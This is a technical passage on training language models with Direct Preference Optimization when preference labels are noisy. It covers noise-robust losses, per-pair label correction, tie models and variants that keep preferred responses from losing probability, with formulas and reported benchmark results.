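Wrong-label rates of 20 to 40 percent are realistic. Gao, Alon and Metzler collected published figures in which crowd workers disagreed with experts on 19 to 37 percent of MT-Bench comparisons, and AI judges and reward models had about the same rates of disagreement. Some of that disagreement comes from differences in taste, so the figures overstate the share of real mistakes.

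In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with some of the labels flipped at random. They used a Skywork reward model to compare the results with DPO trained on the original labels, which scores 50 percent by definition. Ordinary DPO's win rate against this baseline fell to 45.9 percent with 10 percent of labels flipped, 41.7 percent with 20 percent flipped and 34.5 percent with 30 percent flipped.

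The decline is again steeper at higher rates, but it starts earlier than in the T5 experiments. Errors in the original labels may explain part of the earlier start. In a separate test, a reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of UltraFeedback's labels. If the reward model was right each time, flipping another 30 percent at random would bring the true error rate to about 39 percent, close to where the 2024 curve became steep.

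### Two losses that assume a noise rate

A developer who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can account for them in the loss. In 2023, Eric Mitchell proposed label-smoothed DPO, also called conservative DPO (cDPO), and in 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO). Both combine the loss for the label as given with the loss for the reversed label. Let $\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss at margin $m$ and ε the share of wrong labels.

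cDPO weights the two directions by how likely each is to be right:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

The label-smoothed DPO loss has slope $\sigma(m) - (1-\varepsilon)$, where $m$ is the margin in the labelled direction and $\varepsilon$ is the assumed rate of wrong labels. At a rate of 20 percent, the slope is zero when the margin is $\ln 4$. Training increases the margin when it is below that value and reduces it when it is above, whereas ordinary DPO always increases it.

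rDPO instead looks for a combination $a\,\ell(m) + b\,\ell(-m)$ whose average over the wrong labels equals the loss on correct ones. A label is right with probability 1 − ε, and a wrong one exchanges $m$ and −$m$, so the average is

$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\right]\ell(m) + \left[\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)b\right]\ell(-m)$$

where $m$ is now the margin in the correct direction. The first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives

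$$a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad b = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At 20 percent noise the weights are 1.33 and −0.33, so rDPO rewards the model for doing badly on the reversed label. The slope of the loss is σ(m) − 1.33, which is always negative, so training pushes a pair in its labelled direction however wide the margin is. The method relies on wrong labels elsewhere in the data to cancel the excess push.

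The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin in the labelled direction at 20 percent noise, leaving out the common factor β.

| Current margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

All three losses give the most weight to pairs where the model's preference most strongly contradicts the label, which are also the pairs most likely to be mislabeled. They use one noise rate for the whole dataset and can't be used to identify which labels are wrong.

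cDPO also has a less obvious cost. Suppose the model can't distinguish the pairs with wrong labels from the rest. At 20 percent noise, ordinary DPO's average push at a margin of zero is 0.3 in the correct direction, compared with 0.5 for clean labels. With cDPO it drops to 0.18, because smoothing weakens a signal that the wrong labels have already weakened. With rDPO it is back at 0.5, though the individual pushes vary more.

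This ordering matches Luo and colleagues' results with 20 percent of labels flipped, where rDPO scored 46.6 percent, DPO 41.7 and cDPO 36.6. Both corrected losses used the true flip rate, which a developer normally wouldn't know. Even so, rDPO did worse than DPO trained on clean labels.

### Correcting individual labels

Newer methods use the model's implicit margin to check each label. If training on the rest of the data has made the model favour the rejected response, the label may be wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) classifies each pair as clean, flipped or tied.

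1. Compute each pair's implicit margin, as in ordinary DPO.

2. Subtract a running average of recent margins and divide by their standard deviation. A result of −1 means that the pair is one standard deviation below average.

3. Turn this number into three weights that sum to one. A high number favours clean, a low number favours flipped, and the score for a tie is highest near zero.

4. Combine three losses using these weights. The clean loss is ordinary DPO, the flipped loss is DPO with the label reversed, and the tie loss pulls the margin towards zero.

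5. Mix the result with ordinary DPO. The correction counts for more when one state clearly dominates, and not at all during the first 7 percent of training.

If the three states start out equally likely and a pair is one standard deviation below average, the method's default settings give weights of about 2 percent clean, 91 percent flipped and 6 percent tied. After mixing with ordinary DPO, the given label has 26 percent of the total weight and the reversed label 70 percent.

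The subtraction in the second step can give a pair a negative score even when the model agrees with its label. For example, if the average margin is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, a pair with a margin of 0.2 is one standard deviation below average. The starting weights can make up for this by favouring the clean state, but there is still a risk of overcorrection. In a run where Cho and colleagues flipped 5 percent of labels, "flipped" was the most likely state for 26 percent of pairs, though some of the extra pairs may already have had wrong labels.

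RE-PO, from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, has only two states. It alternates between estimating the probability that each label is right and updating the model with that probability as a weight. For a margin $m$ and an overall label reliability η, the probability is

$$w = \frac{\eta\,\sigma(m)}{\eta\,\sigma(m) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(-m)}$$

The loss is the cDPO loss with a separate weight $w$ for each pair in place of 1 − ε. The method also updates η during training, using the average of the weights, and can keep a separate η for each annotator.

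At 80 percent reliability and a margin of −4, $w$ is 0.07 and the push in the labelled direction is 0.05, compared with 0.98 for ordinary DPO. RE-PO therefore gives almost no weight to a label that strongly conflicts with the model's ranking. The pair's own push shrinks but does not change direction, because $w$ is always larger than σ(m) when η is above one half. This differs from Cao and colleagues' description, in which the loss reverses such a pair.

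Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, leaves most labels untouched. It gives each pair a reliability weight. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, one half removes the pair's influence, and 0 reverses its label. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model's ranking contradicts the label by more than a set amount. The method scales the margins by their spread but doesn't subtract the average, so it never flags a pair whose label matches the model's ranking. In the language-model experiments, the settings kept every weight above about 0.54, so suspect pairs lost most of their influence but none had their labels reversed.

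### Results with flipped labels

Luo and colleagues compared the methods after one and two epochs. Every figure is a win rate in percent against DPO trained on the original labels for two epochs.

| Method | Epochs | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 37.8 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| PLC-DPO | 1 | 48.5 | 44.8 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| RW-DPO | 1 | 48.8 | 46.2 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
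| DPO | 2 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | 2 | | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | 2 | | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 2 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 2 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO resisted label noise only with longer training. After two epochs, they did as well with 30 percent of labels flipped as with none. After one epoch, the same amount of flipping lowered their scores by 16 to 17 points, a larger drop than ordinary DPO's, although they scored higher than ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped.

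The methods rank differently on preference accuracy than on win rate. On unseen pairs with the original labels, ordinary DPO ranked 66.7 percent correctly after two epochs of training without flips and 65.3 percent with 30 percent of the training labels flipped. The correction methods started lower and fell further, PLC-DPO from 64.0 to 61.0 percent and RW-DPO from 65.1 to 61.2 percent. At 30 percent flips, cDPO had the highest accuracy, 66.9 percent, but the lowest win rate.

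Cho and colleagues ran their own tests with flipped labels on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, comparing each method with DPO trained on the same data. On the Nectar dataset, PLC-DPO's win rate was 50.0 percent without flips, 56.5 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped and 72.3 percent with 30 percent flipped. It rose partly because ordinary DPO got worse. ROPO, an earlier method that discards suspect pairs but can't reverse them, reached 56.5 and 69.3 percent at the same flip rates. On a second dataset, ROPO was slightly ahead of PLC-DPO at 20 percent and slightly behind at 30 percent. Reversing labels therefore had little advantage over dropping pairs at these rates. Without flips, ROPO's win rate on Nectar was only 25.9 percent, which means it did much worse than ordinary DPO.

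RE-PO did less well in these comparisons, with 49.4 and 55.1 percent on the flipped Nectar data. It did better in Cao and colleagues' own tests, which used UltraFeedback prompts without added flips. There, Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.5 percent with RE-PO, compared with 28.5 for DPO, 29.7 for label smoothing and 28.1 for rDPO. The 35.5 percent came from an initial reliability guess of 0.9, while guesses of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 all gave about 31 percent.

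### How well the methods find the flips

The AUROC, a common measure of detection, is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.731 for PLC-DPO after flipping 20 percent of the labels. The average weight on the flipped state was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others.

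The result was much worse when the flipped pairs were hard ones. The AUROC was 0.29 at a 5 percent flip rate, 0.49 at 20 percent and 0.59 at 30 percent. At the lowest rate, PLC-DPO tended to rate unflipped pairs as more likely to be mislabeled than flipped ones.

Luo and colleagues also found no sign that PLC-DPO targets flipped pairs, even when the flips are random. With 10, 20 and 30 percent of labels flipped, the flipped pairs received 10, 20 and 30 percent of the total correction, the same shares they would get if it were spread evenly. The results may differ from Cho and colleagues' because of when the corrections were measured. Cho and colleagues' figure accumulates over the run, while Luo and colleagues recomputed the corrections from the final model, which had by then trained on every wrong label twice and may have learned to agree with them.

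For RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues used weights from during the second epoch, so the comparison is somewhat uneven. Those weights flagged about 30 percent of the flipped pairs and 11 to 13 percent of the others. Between a quarter and a half of all flagged pairs had flipped labels. A language model's margins are evidently a much poorer guide to which labels are flipped than a simple linear model's. In simulations with the linear model and flips only on clear-cut pairs, the same method caught 95 percent of flips, and 91 percent of its flags were right.

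Oddly, the win rate stayed level even though RW-DPO missed about 70 percent of the flips. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when nobody had flipped any labels. They may be countering errors already in UltraFeedback, since PLC-DPO's flip weight predicted fairly well where a reward model disagreed with the original labels (AUROC 0.779). But that reward model is from the same Skywork family as the judge, so a method that moves towards its preferences would also score well in the main tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO was still preferred to ordinary DPO in 56.75 percent of 200 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, so the gain is probably not just an effect of the Skywork judge.

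### Flips that a single label can't reveal

More accurate margins wouldn't solve the whole problem. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone can detect reversed votes, even knowing the true reward gap $d$ of every pair. In their setting, an annotator votes according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the vote is then reversed with probability one half. Given only the recorded label, the best possible guess about whether the vote was reversed is wrong exactly as often as the original vote favours the worse response. At a gap of 0.2, that is 45 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

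At wide gaps this error rate is about $e^{-|d|}$, so $n$ pairs produce roughly $n e^{-|d|}$ mistakes, and finding every flip requires gaps of about the logarithm of $n$. For 60,000 pairs the gap must be about 11, at which annotators would prefer the better response more than 99.99 percent of the time. If a fixed share of the pairs have gaps below some constant, the chance of finding all the flips goes to zero as the dataset grows.

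The impossibility half of the proof assumes a 50 percent chance that each label was reversed, which is higher than real data should have. Reversals in close pairs are no easier to detect at 20 percent. If a label contradicts a true gap of 0.2, the probability that it was reversed rises only from 20 to 23 percent. At this rate, the best guess for any gap below ln 4 is to trust every label, which catches no reversals.

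These undetectable flips also affect training the least. At a gap of 0.2, a correctly recorded vote favours the better response only 55 percent of the time, so reversing it changes the expected direction of training very little. At a gap of 2, a flip has nearly eight times the average effect and is easier to find.

### Losses that allow ties

Most DPO datasets leave out ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses. Their own alternative is to label such pairs as ties and replace the Bradley-Terry model with one that has three outcomes. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α:

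$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

They set α to ln 3, which gives two equal responses a 50 percent chance of a tie and each response a 25 percent chance of winning. For a pair labelled as a tie, the push on the margin m is σ(α − m) − σ(α + m). This is zero at a margin of zero, −0.37 at a margin of 1 and +0.37 at −1, so training always pulls the margin back towards zero. Ordinary DPO would widen the same pair's margin beyond 1. They also tested the Davidson model, which makes the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities and pulls the margin back more gently.

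Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered the best scores on two translation tasks and on Reddit summaries. Both three-outcome losses avoided the drop. Their best scores were about the same as those of ordinary DPO trained without ties, and the models stayed closer to the reference model. The Rao-Kupper loss also narrowed the spread of margins on unseen Chinese-to-English ties to 1.3, from 13.2 for DPO trained only on clear pairs. A developer who only wants a higher task score could discard the ties and do about as well with ordinary DPO.

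PLC-DPO doesn't need tie labels. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30 percent of UltraFeedback pairs with randomly labelled pairs whose responses had equal ratings, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3 to 68.5 percent. The tie state was probably not the main reason for this rise. On human-labelled pairs, the average tie weight was only slightly higher where most annotators had chosen a tie (0.10) than where they had agreed on a winner (0.08). Removing the tie state lowered the average win rate on the standard data from 59.0 to 57.6 percent, whereas removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6 percent.

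### Cleaning the data before training

Developers can also look for wrong labels before training starts. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested a filter that kept a pair only if a reward model scored one response well above the other. A threshold of 80 percent confidence removed over half the data but still improved the results when errors were more likely on close pairs. It didn't help when labels were flipped at random, because wrong labels were then as common among clear pairs as among close ones. A threshold of 99 percent removed too much data and made the results worse.

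That filter evidently used only the size of the gap, since a threshold of 50 percent removed nothing. A reward model also scores one response in each pair higher, and a randomly flipped label on a clear pair would contradict that ranking. Dropping the contradicted pairs or swapping their labels should catch many of the flips that the filter missed. The earlier experiments by Deng and colleagues support this, because the pairs whose margins contradicted their labels were by far the worst to train on.

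Swapping labels works only if the reward model is right. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments it was right by definition, because the same model defined the true preferences. In practice, reward models make mistakes, sometimes by a wide margin. Swapping labels on weaker evidence is even riskier. For example, swapping the labels on the hardest 40 percent of pairs did not help Selective DPO.

This literature has no comparable test of manual checking. If each annotator is independently wrong 20 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 10 percent of the time and a majority of five about 6 percent. Extra votes help much less on close pairs. With a reward gap of 0.2, each vote goes to the worse response 45 percent of the time, and a majority of three picks it 43 percent of the time. Extra votes are therefore more useful on pairs where a reward model scores the rejected response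 much higher than the preferred one.

If a dataset records which annotator gave each label, developers can also estimate each annotator's reliability. Cao and colleagues did this with RE-PO on MultiPref, which has 227 annotators. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 41.1 percent with RE-PO, compared with 36.7 percent with ordinary DPO.

### When a model confirms its own errors

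PLC-DPO, RE-PO and RW-DPO all use the model being trained to judge the labels it learns from. If the model starts out wrong about some kind of answer, these methods will treat the correct labels as unreliable, and the model will learn less from them and become more confident in its mistake. Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO could fail this way if the starting model is badly misaligned, though they didn't see it happen with the instruction-tuned models they used.

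The labels alone are not always enough to determine which preferences are correct. In RW-DPO, reversing every label and replacing each weight $w$ with $1 - w$ leaves the objective unchanged, so a dataset with 30 percent wrong labels is equivalent to one with 70 percent wrong. The method avoids the 70 percent interpretation only by starting from ordinary DPO, which assumes the labels are correct. Even this starting point can fail when errors follow a pattern. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, no method recovered the right direction when 40 percent of labels were wrong and the errors were concentrated on pairs with a particular irrelevant feature.

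Cho and colleagues limit the danger by delaying corrections and applying them weakly when no state dominates. Without these two safeguards, the average win rate fell from 59.0 to 48.9 percent, slightly below ordinary DPO. Extending the delay from 7 to 30 percent of training barely changed detection (AUROC 0.734), which suggests that early mistakes weren't building up in that run. But a delay can't help with errors that the model and its reference copy share from the start.

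Label correction is most likely to mistake a correct label for a wrong one when the question is beyond the model's ability, as with the long addition problem that was hard for Mistral-7B. If the model favours the wrong sum, label correction treats the right label as suspect and may train the model towards the error. This could make the model worse at arithmetic even as win rates rise. The tests of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO measured win rates and preference accuracy, but not mathematics.

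## Loss functions that protect the preferred response

Filtering and label correction change the data. Developers can also keep every pair and change the loss so that training stops lowering the preferred response's probability. Most such losses leave the two gradients alone and change only how strongly each training step follows them. Let $w^+$ be the weight on the preferred response's gradient and $w^-$ the weight on the rejected one's. A small step with learning rate η then changes the preferred log-probability by about

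$$\eta\left(w^+\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - w^-\langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right)$$

In the earlier pair where both responses fell, with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the preferred response stops falling when $4w^+ \ge 5w^-$, which is the earlier lower limit of 5/4 on $w^+/w^-$. The upper limit is 9/5, and the gap between the two responses shrinks when the ratio exceeds 4.

Below, $u^+$ and $u^-$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses relative to the reference model, so DPO's implicit margin is $m = \beta(u^+ - u^-)$.

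### More weight on the preferred response

A retention term adds the SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss. With this addition, DPO becomes regularized preference optimization (RPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta(u^+ - u^-)\right) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

The new term adds λ to $w^+$ and leaves $w^-$ unchanged, so the ratio becomes $1 + \lambda/(\beta\sigma(-m))$. With β = 0.1 and a margin of zero, λ must be at least 0.0125 for the example pair. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) uses the same term but leaves the reference model out of the margin.

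The ratio grows during training because DPO's weights shrink as the margin widens, while λ stays fixed. If the gradients in the example don't change, then with λ = 0.0125 the ratio passes 9/5 at a margin of about 1.7, and both responses start to become more likely. At a margin of about 3.1, the ratio reaches 4 and the gap stops growing. *Rethinking DPO* argues more generally that a retention term strong enough to correct DPO fully ends up dominating training, which raises the risk of overfitting.

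Values of λ are hard to compare between papers because some sum the SFT loss over a response's tokens and others average it. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five values from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03. At 0.5, the retention term was about as large as the initial DPO loss of 0.69. The SFT loss was therefore about 1.4, which is far too small for a sum over a whole response, so it was presumably averaged per token. If so, λ = 0.03 adds 0.00015 to the preferred weight for a 200-token response. The example pair would need 0.00125 even at β = 0.01, so the setting with the best win rate may have been too weak to stop many early falls in the preferred response's probability.

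DPO-Positive (DPOP) protects the preferred response only when it has become less likely than under the reference model. In the form given by *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta(u^+ - u^-) - \lambda\max(0, -u^+)\right)$$

The penalty is zero while $u^+$ is positive. Once $u^+$ is negative, the ratio is $1 + \lambda/\beta$ regardless of the margin, so with β = 0.1 the example pair needs λ = 0.025. Yuan and colleagues used λ = 50, which nearly prevents the preferred response from falling below its reference level. Just above that level, ordinary DPO lowers both responses, and just below it, the penalty raises both sharply. If the steps are small, these effects average out to a ratio of 5/4, which holds the preferred response steady while the rejected one keeps falling.

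Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the Reddit summaries with nine losses. Four of them, including CPO and DPOP, explicitly reward a higher probability for the preferred response, and all four consistently raised that probability.

### Less weight on the rejected response

Yang and colleagues get a similar effect by shrinking the rejected response's part of the margin. Their DPO-Shift loss multiplies it by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

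$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Shift}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta u^+ - f\beta u^-\right)$$

The ratio is $1/f$, so the example pair needs $f$ to be 0.8 or lower. At exactly 0.8, the preferred response's probability doesn't change and the gap grows by 2.2 units per step, compared with 3 under DPO. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever the gradients overlap in the usual way, lowering $f$ protects the preferred response better but teaches the model less about which response is preferred.

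DPO-Shift also distinguishes between the three outcomes in the first section's example, which all had a loss of 0.20 under DPO. With $f = 0.8$, the loss is 0.18 if both log-probabilities rise, 0.24 if they move apart and 0.37 if both fall. Setting $f$ above 1 reverses this order, because the loss then falls when both log-probabilities drop by the same amount. When Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$ on Llama 3-8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

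A fixed $f$ treats a near-tie and a clear-cut pair the same way. MaPPO, a method in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026), instead uses reward scores to soften the push on the rejected response. The motivating example is a pair scored 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, where both answers are good and neither should be pushed down strongly. Unlike most of the losses described here, MaPPO uses the quality gap directly. Lan reports gains on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which all rely on judge models.

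### Limits on the margin

IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared distance from a target gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(u^+ - u^- - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.1, IPO's target for the gap is 5, and training narrows any gap that exceeds it. Both gradients have the same weight, so the log-probability of the example pair's preferred response still falls under IPO, but the fall ends sooner. It loses 1 unit for every 3 by which the gap grows, so it has lost about 1.7 when the gap reaches 5. Under DPO, reaching an implicit margin of 3 takes a gap of 30, by which point it has lost 10. In Yuan and colleagues' Mistral run, the average per-token log-probabilities of both responses still fell under IPO.

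According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Cal-DPO calibrates the implicit rewards so that the preferred response's reward doesn't fall. SPPO, another such loss, sets a high target for the preferred response and a low one for the rejected response. In the Mistral run, SPPO made the preferred summaries more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

### A steady total for the pair

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) try to keep the total probability of the two responses in a pair steady, so that it doesn't move to other responses. Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a pair labels B as better than A. DPO can lower the probabilities of both A and B, which raises C's even though no one compared C with anything. If A and B must still total 0.7, probability can only move from A to B.

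Whole-response probabilities are too small and too dependent on length for this to work directly, so the method uses $\bar\pi$, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. It adds this penalty to a length-normalized version of DPO:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^2$$

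If the total has fallen, the penalty makes both responses more likely. It adds to the weight on the preferred gradient and subtracts from the weight on the rejected one, so the ratio of preferred to rejected weight rises. At the start of training the total hasn't changed, so the penalty has no effect. On UltraFeedback, the method (N-DPO) kept the preferred responses about as likely as before.

Im and colleagues also examined which tokens account for the fall in the preferred response's log-probability under DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest fall in each response was typically about 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. Two or three tokens may therefore account for most of the loss in a response that loses 20 overall. This helps explain how a model can write better answers while its preferred responses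 become far less likely. N-DPO mainly reduced these extreme falls and had little effect on the other tokens.

### Changing how the gradients interact

Since no fixed ratio suits every pair, Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own norm:

$$\frac{g^+}{\lVert g^+\rVert} - \frac{g^-}{\lVert g^-\rVert}$$

This sets the ratio to $\lVert g^-\rVert/\lVert g^+\rVert$, which is 3/2 for the example pair and falls inside the range from 5/4 to 9/5. It works for any single pair whose gradients point in different directions, because their inner product is then less than the product of their norms. However, training must compute a separate gradient and norm for each response in every pair, and steps on other pairs can still lower the preferred response's probability.

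Their other proposal removes much of the overlap between the gradients. The model learns a mask that selects which tokens count in the margin, and a penalty keeps the number of selected tokens small. In the earlier example about boiling water, the mask should keep "100" and "50" and drop the shared ending. The gain of 0.8$s$ for "100" then stays the same regardless of the ending's length, at least in the simplified model where positions don't affect each other. Yuan and colleagues outline both designs without testing them.

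### Divergences that resist displacement

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* looks for the problem in DPO's measure of distance from the reference model. The derivation of DPO uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which belongs to a larger family:

$$D_f(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

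KL divergence has $f(t) = t\log t$. With $t^+$ and $t^-$ for the two responses' probability ratios, the corresponding loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{f} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta f'(t^+) - \beta f'(t^-)\right)$$

Earlier work required $f$ to be convex. The 2026 paper proves that, for a smooth $f$ whose slope has a limit at zero, the loss follows from the original goal if and only if that limit is minus infinity. Under this condition, the ideal model gives every response a nonzero probability.

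The link to displacement comes from a second proof that the same loss also follows from a flawed version of the goal, in which the distance penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose $f$ is lowest at $t = c$, where $c$ is at most 1, and a training response has a ratio above $c$. Moving its excess probability to an unseen response with at least as high a reward lowers the penalty without reducing the reward. Such a response almost certainly exists, because the dataset contains only two of the countless possible answers to a prompt. The ideal model for the flawed goal therefore gives every training response at most $c$ times its reference probability. For KL divergence, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37, so both members of a pair lose at least 63 percent of their reference probability.

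To avoid this forced fall, $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above. The paper proves that this condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The argument concerns ideal solutions, so it explains why the loss allows the probabilities of both responses to fall, but not how a given training run produces that result.

The proposed loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. In terms of log-probability changes, it is

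$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SquaredPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[u^+e^{-u^+} - u^-e^{-u^-}\right]\right)$$

At the start of training, the two gradients have equal weight, so the example pair's preferred response still falls at first. The exponentials provide the protection. With β = 0.01, a rejected response whose log-probability has fallen by 6 adds 24 to the quantity inside the sigmoid, compared with 0.06 under DPO. The loss is then practically zero, and training on the pair stops. If the preferred response has fallen further than the rejected one, its gradient has the larger weight, which helps it recover. The formula also limits gains by pushing a preferred response back down once it is more than $e$ times as likely as under the reference model.

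The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's summaries of 512 posts with those of the starting model. The experiment also tested χPO, whose $f$ is lowest at 0.57, between the minimum points of the other two losses. The figures are win rates in percent.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
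| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

After two and four epochs, the three losses ranked in the order the theory predicts. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6 percent kept falling in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2 percent under SquaredPO. For Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6 percent under DPO and 1.6 percent under SquaredPO.

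SquaredPO clearly prevented the damage from overtraining. But its summaries never did noticeably better than the starting model's, so it may have avoided harm partly because it changed the model little. After one epoch, the usual length of a DPO run, models trained with the three losses scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2 to 29.6 percent, length-controlled) and MT-Bench (7.90 to 7.93).

### Whether protection makes a better model

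DPO-Shift offers a direct check, because Yang and colleagues measured both the probabilities of preferred responses and the quality of the models. On unseen preferred responses from UltraFeedback, the typical probability per token was about 0.05 after DPO and 0.22 after DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$. Because these probabilities multiply, the gap is much larger over a whole response. Yet at the same setting, Llama 3-8B scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.51 after DPO, and Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 with either loss.

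Other settings did better, with the best of 16 scoring 6.74 for Llama and 7.04 for Qwen. But only seven of the 16 beat DPO on Llama, and only three did on Qwen. With so many settings and a benchmark of 80 questions, some would probably beat DPO by chance. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons with DPO when $f$ was close to 1. However, the judge in those comparisons was given the dataset's reference answer and rated closeness to it as well as quality, which favours a model that keeps such answers likely.

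Results for retention terms depend on the task. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that adding a retention term to DPO modestly improved Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's results on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, but didn't consistently help with summarization. In the experiments described earlier, a retention term prevented refusal rates from falling but didn't prevent Qwen3.5-4B's collapse in routing.

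N-DPO provides the most favourable evidence on general abilities. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9 percent on general benchmarks. A 9 percent gain would raise a score of 50 to 54.5, a larger change than most in this literature. But N-DPO also averages log-probabilities over tokens, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain.

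### Twenty losses on one task

Most papers that propose a loss test it with their own data and settings. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, March 2026) compared 20 preference losses using the same code, data and starting model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. That model generated the preference pairs from GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The study ran each loss five times, with its published default settings and a different random seed each time, and measured accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

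| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60% | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36% | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16% | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.43% | +1.67 | 0.219 |
| DPO | 49.76% | | |
| APO | 48.07% | −1.70 | 0.318 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

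The other ten losses scored between 45.8 and 51.0 percent. With 19 comparisons, about one should fall below p = 0.05 by chance, so Li lowered the threshold to 0.0026 (0.05 divided by 19). At that threshold, no loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With five runs per loss, the test can't reliably detect modest gains. By a rough calculation, a difference would have to be about 7 points to pass this test most of the time, yet DPOP's 3.85 points would matter to a developer if they were real. In addition, each of the top six losses rewards the preferred response separately, calibrates its reward or limits the margin. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from grouping the losses after seeing the results, and APO, the family that includes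 APO-zero, doesn't fit it.

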